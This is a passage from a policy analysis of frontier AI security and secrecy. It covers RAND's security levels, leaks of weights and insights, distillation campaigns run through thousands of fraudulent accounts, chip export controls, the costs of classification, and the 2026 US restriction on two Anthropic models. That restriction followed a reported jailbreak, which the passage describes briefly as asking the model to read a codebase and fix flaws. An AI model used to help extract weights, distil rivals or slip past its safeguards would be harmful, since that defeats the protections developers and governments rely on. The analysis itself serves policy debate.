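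Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding kept it up for about a year and still had the files eight months later. A professional intelligence service would presumably do better. The case is weaker evidence about what a rival gains from such a theft, because Ding took plans for hardware and infrastructure, not model weights, and the Justice Department's account doesn't mention a working supercomputer.

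Weights have leaked too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps two, of models that were among the best of their day. The examples came from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. Unauthorised access is less serious than theft of the weights, but it still lets intruders use the model to search for software flaws or collect its answers for distillation.

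These are only the cases that became public, so a spy who copied a model last year and kept quiet about it would not appear among them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines security by the attacker it should stop. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
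| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine work | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND says levels 1 to 4 would "likely" stop most of the attacks they are designed for, but says only that level 5, the highest, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

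Level 5 calls for sealed data centres, vetted staff and checks on hardware for hidden flaws, and is hard to combine with selling access to a model. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades cryptographers have had to test whether a key stays secret through millions of uses.

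The leading companies do not publish their own ratings on this scale, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. In a talk titled *Security*, a researcher estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. If that is right, they are prepared for someone like Ding but not for a foreign intelligence service. According to CSIS, the FBI has warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies.

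### Staff who leave

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels from model weights to algorithmic insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could get hold of an insight. The experts thought even an amateur could get insights in some of these ways, including from a company's former employees. They worried most about people, including staff who give something away in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Some said an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

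Joining a competitor is easy in California, where several of the leading companies are based, because the state refuses to enforce most agreements that prohibit it. Trade secret law forbids an engineer to take files or reveal confidential methods. But she can't forget which experiments failed at her old company, and the company would struggle to prove in court that she had used that knowledge to avoid repeating them.

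Most of these moves are probably between American companies, so a secret can spread to other companies without leaving the country. But this gives foreign spies more places to look, and they need to breach only the least secure company that knows the method.

Stopping this kind of leak takes much more than guarding a server. To protect insights, level 5 would require all work to take place at approved sites on isolated networks. Staff would need government clearances or an equivalent, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

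### Independent discovery

Security cannot stop another team from having the same idea. British government cryptographers kept public-key encryption secret, but American academics independently discovered it within a few years. Once a product shows that something works, competitors also know which direction to search in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an AI insight that outsiders can easily notice. Several companies released such models soon after o1.

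By one estimate, some insights give their owners an advantage for only weeks, while others might last for years. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to steal or reinvent than a simple idea. The public evidence is biased towards short-lived secrets, because nobody outside a company can count the ones it has kept.

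How far ahead a secret puts its owner is separate from how long it stays secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the imaginary five-page method that halves the computing needed for training would put its owner about eight months ahead. The owner would keep that lead until somebody else found the method or an equally good one. At Epoch AI's faster estimate of a tenfold improvement each year, the lead would be less than four months.

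### Distillation

A company can distil a rival's model without a spy by opening accounts, asking the model a very large number of questions, and training its own model on the answers.

OpenAI suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek had built its R1 model partly by distilling o1. That April, the House select committee on China called unlawful distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely" in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Anthropic made more detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

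Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the copies gained. But the scale is large enough to matter, since by Epoch AI's figures MiniMax may have collected 25 times as much text as was once needed to transfer much of a reasoning model's ability.

Distillation can also begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or limiting access to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, the copier learns what the model can do but not necessarily how its developer trained it, so the training method may stay secret even while its benefits spread.

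### What the gap between models measures

In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American frontier, a somewhat shorter lag than usual. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

The gap of about five months measures how long a rival takes to reach the same scores by any route, so it can be shorter or longer than the life of any particular American AI secret. A Chinese company might match a model using different methods while the original secret remains safe. Or it might know every detail of an American method and remain five months behind because it lacks chips.

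Benchmarks can understate the gap. A company can train its model on the kinds of problem they contain, or distil those skills from an American model, without matching American models at less familiar work. The comparison also includes only released American models, so the true gap is wider if an American laboratory keeps a stronger model for its own use.

Even so, the gap limits what a wall around weights can achieve. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. A foreign rival's intelligence service would steal the weights in February under the company's current security, but would need two years under far better security. Without stealing anything, the rival would finish an equally capable model of its own in June. The better security therefore delays the rival by four months, from February to June. The remaining 19 months of protection add nothing, at least against this rival.

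A four-month delay could still be valuable. Software companies could repair flaws before a hostile state could search for them, though the slow pace of repairs since Project Glasswing began suggests they would not finish. The AI company would also gain a similar delay with each new model. If AI begins to greatly speed up AI research, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, a four-month lead could matter much more than it does now.

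The benefit of security depends on how fast the rival can advance on its own. If a chip shortage delayed the rival's own model from June until November, the same security would gain nine months.

### Are chips the new plutonium?

Secrecy was one obstacle to building an atomic bomb, and obtaining the nuclear material was another. The Soviet Union obtained much of the American plutonium design through espionage by 1945, but did not test a bomb until August 1949. It first had to find uranium and build a reactor to produce plutonium. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper in 1976, had no way to make plutonium.

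Advanced chips play a similar part in training frontier models. They are expensive physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a training method is of little use without them. Even DeepSeek, which is sometimes cited as proof that clever methods can replace chips, has spent well over $500 million on hardware, according to analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The claim about DeepSeek rests on the $5.6 million it reported spending on the final training run for its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier experiments.

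The comparison with a bomb design works less well for stolen weights, which are more like a finished bomb. A thief needs only a few chips to run a frontier model, so stealing the weights removes most of the physical barrier for someone who wants to use one copy to plan a cyberattack. Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once would take many more chips.

Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, while a plutonium bomb still requires kilograms of plutonium. And a company can rent chips in another country over the internet, which nobody can do with fissile material.

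Until recently, Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

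The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If so, the five-month gap measured in July may not hold in 2027. But a company that cannot train its own models has more reason to steal or distil somebody else's. Tighter chip controls therefore make good security more valuable and more likely to be attacked.

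### Futile secrecy or weak security?

Some people conclude that secrecy is futile. A company that stopped every theft would still lose its insights through departing staff, and competitors would discover many of them on their own. Anyone who uses the product can see that an ability exists and collect answers for distillation. On this view, the government should expect other countries to have similar models within months and focus on preparing for them.

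Aschenbrenner and others who want tighter security draw the opposite conclusion. If the laboratories are at level 3 or below, the past few years show how fast secrets spread when companies guard them poorly. An unsophisticated theft that went on for a year is a reason to improve security. Nobody has tried guarding frontier AI at level 5, so past leaks cannot prove that strong protection would fail.

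Which side is right depends on how rivals are obtaining the secrets. Better security should reduce theft and the use of fraudulent accounts, but independent discovery would continue however secure the laboratories became. Nobody has measured how much each route helps keep the gap between American and Chinese models small. If the leading companies reached level 4 and the gap stayed the same, the case that protecting secrets is futile would be much stronger.

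The existing evidence favours the advocates of security on weights, which nobody can rediscover by accident, and the sceptics on most algorithmic insights.

### Security standards without classification

A law on guarding weights could require developers to reach a set security level before they train a model likely to have dangerous abilities, let inspectors test their defences, and fine developers that fell short. American power companies already have to meet cybersecurity standards on similar terms. Because the weights would remain the company's property and the law would not stop its researchers from publishing papers, a court would have much less reason to treat the law as a prior restraint.

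Companies' voluntary security promises have been uneven. An earlier blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and doubted that the company was on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for level 4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Spending more on security than rivals also puts a company at a disadvantage, which a common legal minimum would reduce.

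Level 3 would be a reasonable place to start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably achieve it while still operating like ordinary businesses, although staff would notice the restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 are harder because secure buildings, vetted staff and trusted suppliers can take years to arrange, and companies may need government help. A law that took effect only once a model was clearly dangerous would therefore come too late.

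Regulators would also need something more precise than RAND's levels, which its researchers present as benchmarks and not as a complete compliance standard. Work on this has begun. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and the think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5. CSIS suggests the gentler step of designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. This would give them more federal threat intelligence and faster help after an attack, but it would not by itself force them to improve their security.

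Some people who worry about an arms race object to Level 5 security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Security in that world would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. Level 5 security in both the United States and China would remove much of that visibility.

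A standard for weights would also not stop secrets from spreading in other ways. The company could still sell answers that a rival might use for distillation, lose staff to competitors, or release the weights itself unless another law prevented it. Congress could extend the standard to algorithmic insights, but at the higher levels it would begin to resemble the classification system it was meant to avoid. RAND's level 4 for insights includes reviewing what employees publish and restricting their international travel, and level 5 adds security clearances.

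## What would secrecy cost?

The higher levels of a security standard for algorithmic insights would work much like classification, with clearances and official limits on what staff may publish. The Corson panel thought that closing off research usually does a country more harm than good. But the panel was judging universities, which shared almost everything, and frontier AI companies already keep most of their methods secret.

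Commercial secrecy is looser than classification, though. A company hides a method from competitors, but its own engineers can usually discuss it regardless of nationality, and the company can publish it or show it to an outside tester when it chooses. A secrecy law could prohibit all of these discussions and disclosures.

### Slower and duplicated research

The National Academies panel wrote that restricting information provides short-term security "at a price". It supported this with examples such as the transistor, but never estimated the price.

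Nuclear classification stopped some research, including four companies' work on gas centrifuges and, for a time, KMS Fusion's work with lasers. Nobody knows what these companies would have found otherwise, so the loss is hard to measure.

Secrecy also makes people repeat work. American academics had to reinvent the public-key encryption that British cryptographers had kept secret. Paul Gray, the former MIT president, recalled in *Security versus Openness*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that security officials came "very close" to classifying MIT's research on it in the late 1970s. If they had, someone might have had to discover the method, which now protects online payments, a third time.

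Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer, because fewer people can check them. American secrecy helped prolong the German mistake about graphite, which benefited the United States during the war. Under a secrecy law for AI, the team with the wrong result could just as easily be at another American company.

These cases show that secrecy can slow research, but not by how much. They also come from fields where scientists would otherwise have published or continued their work. If two AI companies already hide their failed experiments from each other, classifying those experiments would cause little extra duplicated work between them. It would cause more inside each company if engineers on one project could no longer ask those on another what had failed.

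### Foreign staff and clearances

Security clearances normally require US citizenship. The deemed export rules are looser because they treat permanent residents like citizens, but they still apply to staff on work visas. Either requirement would affect a large part of the AI workforce.

The most recent figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 34% worked in the United States and 41% in China, but only 13% had a first degree from an American university. About 89% of American-trained researchers stay in the country, so they make up roughly 12% of the sample, or about a third of those working in the United States. By this calculation, about two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States took their first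 degree abroad.

The country where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born, and many foreign-born researchers have become citizens. The share who could not get a clearance is therefore lower than two-thirds, but how much lower is unclear. An older report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that more than half of the American AI workforce was born abroad.

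Conference authors may also differ from company staff. An analysis by The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to a Chinese news article, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 27% of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019 had a Chinese first degree. Some company teams depend almost entirely on immigrants. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all immigrants and seven of them born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

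In June 2026 the US government briefly barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The order included the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order can also cover employees who reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Under such an order, a company whose engineers write code with its newest model would have to take it away from any who are foreign nationals.

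Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are not citizens. If a law required clearances for everyone who knows a valuable training method, most of the 300 would have to stop work, and the other 700 might wait months for their background checks. If the law covered only the 40 people who can read the full weights, the laboratory could probably fill those jobs with citizens. Restricting access to weights would therefore disrupt staffing much less than restricting access to ideas.

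The citizens who remained would probably become less productive as well. Pousada reports in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* that immigrants are 16% of American inventors and produce 23% of patents. Using a simple model, Pousada attributes 32% of innovation to immigrants, more than half of it through the help they give US-born collaborators. Pousada measures that help by how collaborators' work changed after an inventor died early. The study covers inventors in general, so the effect in AI could be larger or smaller.

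Some of the excluded researchers might take their knowledge to a rival. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still there and only ten had moved to Chinese institutions. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company that later released Kimi K3. A clearance rule for company laboratories would not have stopped him, because he learned his trade as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where he published widely cited papers. People who favour vetting could still cite him as proof of the danger of training foreign researchers.

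The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The Carnegie Endowment found that the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. But for every American-trained researcher in China, about 30 Chinese-trained ones work in the United States, so the United States has far more to lose from a rule based on nationality.

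### Outside checks on safety

Researchers outside a company can learn some things about a model only if they have its weights. With the weights, they can record the network's internal activity as it answers, and switch off parts of it to see what changes. They can retrain the model to test whether its safeguards survive. They can keep an exact copy so that another team can repeat the experiment a year later. When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders mostly see its answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

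The Trump administration accepted this point in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls open models "essential for academic research" because rigorous experiments often need the weights and training data. The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Published papers and test results let outsiders check a company's work. If a company describes a new safety method, other laboratories can test it on their own models. If it publishes a test's questions along with the score, others can run the test again. If the test is secret, outsiders can't repeat it to check the company's claim that its model passed.

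Outside testing doesn't always require publication. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped its teams test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The testers found no general way around the safeguards, though someone later showed the government what may have been a narrow one. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a Commerce Department report, describes the further option of giving the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public.

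Outside evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for access to its models, and some companies have already sought control over what evaluators publish. Classification would make access even harder to get because evaluators would need security clearances. According to Lawfare, non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, so most new PhDs in those fields would not qualify.

The loss would be limited for closed models, since outside researchers never had their weights. They often study open-weight models instead and hope the results carry over to closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing weights, American safety researchers would presumably study Chinese models even more.

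### Small companies

Much of the cost of handling secrets is fixed. A company needs secure premises, security staff and vetted employees whether it has 50 researchers or 5,000. It also normally needs a government agency or an existing contractor to sponsor it before it can handle classified work. This requirement favours companies that officials already know.

Suppose these measures cost at least $30 million a year. A company with a $10 billion research budget would spend 0.3% of it on secrecy, while a start-up with $60 million would spend half. These figures are invented. A small company could use a smaller building, but it could not shrink every cost in proportion. It would also find it harder to keep paying staff who were waiting for clearances. Lawfare reports that immigrants help launch most of the top American AI start-ups, so citizenship rules could exclude a start-up's founders.

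Start-ups would also have less to build on. The NTIA credited open weights with bringing more people into AI research and weakening the market control of a few large developers. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (July 2026) reported that limits on access to advanced American models were increasing companies' interest in open alternatives. If American secrecy made domestic models harder to get, some business would go to the Chinese developers that secrecy was meant to hold back.

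### Hidden failures

Secrecy can protect the people who handle a secret as well as the secret itself. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold its report on a B-29 bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The Air Force had argued that the plane was testing secret equipment. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

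The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. But outsiders who cannot see a document will find it hard to prove why it was classified. An AI company could also benefit from secrecy. If its model failed a safety test and the result became secret, customers and investors might never learn of the failure, even if the company had done nothing to fix it.

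The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives a current example of this risk. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for cyber ability and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch an error. The government also chooses the "trusted partners" that get early access to the models, but has published no selection criteria. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with cleared staff assess the standard, and that a civilian agency publish the selection criteria. Both changes would keep the sensitive tests secret.

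Public argument can also expose weak decisions. Anthropic complained that the government's June letter gave no details of its security concern, and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Others could weigh that argument because Anthropic was free to publish it. If the order itself had been classified, the company would have had to switch off its models without telling customers why.

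### How much of this would be new?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that AI companies have already closed most of their research, so a secrecy law would take away much less than it would have taken from universities in 1982. This is largely right about exchanges between companies. The National Academies panel found that industry executives generally accepted secrecy in defence contracts, but worried that tighter export controls would obstruct communication between their own offices on different continents. A law that divided an AI company's staff by nationality or project would similarly obstruct communication within a single building.

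Congress could also exempt safety findings. That would work well for a report that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but less well for a study of how models reason, because the same finding could help developers make models more capable. An official would have to decide which findings were safe to publish, and researchers would need a quick answer and a way to appeal. The exemption would also be of little use to researchers who could not get access to the model.

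The more serious reply is that one leak could do more harm than all the lost research. Suppose a stolen model would cause $500 billion in damage, and strict secrecy would cut the chance of a theft this year from 4% to 2%. The expected saving would be $10 billion, which might well exceed the cost of protecting one set of weights. But secrecy would save less if a rival soon built an equally dangerous model. Keeping training methods secret usually brings less benefit and does much more harm to research and staffing.

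### Washington's position on open-weight models

The US government has weighed many of these drawbacks of secrecy in studying open-weight models, whose developers give up secrecy completely. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the models' risks and benefits. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, collected 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

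The NTIA asked how much danger open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found that open weights let people use AI without sending private data to another company. But once a developer releases the weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see how people use it nor take it back. The agency concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, including on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also warned that a model might not be proven dangerous until after its release.

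The Trump administration took a more favourable view in the 2025 Action Plan. It left the decision to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It valued these models for research and start-ups, and wanted American ones to become the standard that other countries build on.

That position still seems to hold in late 2026. The administration's voluntary review of new frontier models, whose rules it had no plans to publish, exempts American open-weight models, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption after a White House meeting with technology companies. Oddly, a company may therefore face a review if it keeps its weights on guarded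 servers, but not if it gives them to everybody. The exemption makes sense only as long as American open models stay well behind the most dangerous closed ones.

Support for open models is less secure than the exemption suggests. In August the White House left them off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM had endorsed open weights in July, though Nvidia sells the chips that run them (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

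The evidence has also changed since the NTIA wrote its report. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April. With that lag, open models would have matched its cyber abilities between August and November. The government can restrict new American releases, but not Chinese ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at some points in the process, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

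### Measuring the costs

The June order could provide better evidence on staffing. Anthropic could compare the work of employees who lost access to the two models with that of similar colleagues who kept it. The leading companies could also report, in aggregate, how many of their researchers lack citizenship and how many of those handle weights.

Duplicated research is harder to count, but once a secret method became public, each company could tell an independent researcher how much computing it had used searching for that method or repeating experiments that others knew had failed. This would show how much computing commercial secrecy already wastes, and so how much more a law could waste.

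To measure how much secrecy hinders safety research, a company could give one group of outside researchers a model's weights and another group ordinary access, then count the serious faults each group found in three months. If the group without the weights found nearly as many, keeping weights secret would hinder safety research less than critics of secrecy fear.

The government could publish what companies of different sizes spend on clearances and secure buildings, and how long they wait for approval. It could also let independent, cleared assessors re-examine a random sample of its secret decisions about models a year later and publish how many were wrong.

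## What happened when Washington restricted frontier models in 2026?

The US government has twice used export law to control frontier models without classifying them. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of model weights, but nobody enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, then withdrew the order 18 days later.

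### The January 2025 rule on weights

A week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department created a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to send such weights abroad if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. In its official summary, BIS limited the category to closed-weight models, so a developer could publish its weights for everyone without a licence.

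Companies from listed favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met security guidelines. BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign developers trained on controlled American chips, including versions later compressed or trained further. The rule was fairly close to a high wall, since it protected one kind of file and set conditions for storing it. But those conditions covered only weights sent abroad, so the rule did not require American companies to improve security on their own servers.

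Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although legal commentators have often described it as rescinded from the time of the announcement. On 12 May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told the GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. The GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

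The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that the rule had "never been enforced". The law firm Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed.

Commerce therefore still had a category for closed weights when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Using that category would have required the department to revive a policy it had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and the policy would have covered other companies' models too. It would also have done little to restrict Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights.

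### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review

Ten days before it restricted Anthropic's models, the administration had chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
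2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

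A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for requiring licences, but another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Those powers include export control, so Commerce could restrict a model ten days after the order without breaching it.

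The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Trump left the term "covered frontier model" undefined. It also warns that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models on federal systems could also attract attackers.

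On 5 June Trump followed the order with NSPM-11, a memorandum that sets terms for companies supplying AI to national security agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. They could share information, run joint tests and provide technical support. Of Trump's measures that June, this offer of help came closest to building a wall around model weights.

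### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which was particularly good at finding software flaws, was meant for government bodies and selected companies.

The government then learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks also said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

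Anthropic described something much less serious. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Both accounts could describe the same demonstration. A model that finds a flaw in order to repair it has also found something an attacker could use. The dispute is therefore about how serious the flaws were, and whether a hostile user gained anything from Fable that another model would not have provided. Commerce gave no details on either point in its letter.

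That letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The restriction covered the company's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relayed Bloomberg's report on the letter and the penalties it threatened.

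Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

The shutdown may have been closer to what officials wanted than the wording of the letter suggests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that they first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Export law let Commerce act at once, but only against exports and foreign nationals. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* similarly considers the focus on foreigners most likely a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available. It was responding to Europeans who saw the order as an attempt to cut them off.

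More than 80 people in cybersecurity, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, publicly urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many defenders use such models to find flaws before attackers do, so the shutdown also took a tool away from defenders.

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic had addressed the risks that had concerned the government. The company no longer needed a licence to provide the model to named institutions and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

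On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, ending the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports.

### Who was left out

Commerce imposed the order without a formal review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed this to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and said the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials elsewhere in the administration had discussed the models. But Kessler's answer means the agencies Trump had just asked to judge AI cyber abilities, including the NSA, had no guaranteed say in the order.

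Congress learned of the order after it was issued. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress had required for controls on emerging technology.

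Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, only days before the letter arrived. That protection mattered to Anthropic because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

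### The powers that Commerce cited

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can act at once because it does not have to propose a rule and invite comments. It had often sent such notices to chip companies about particular customers in China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

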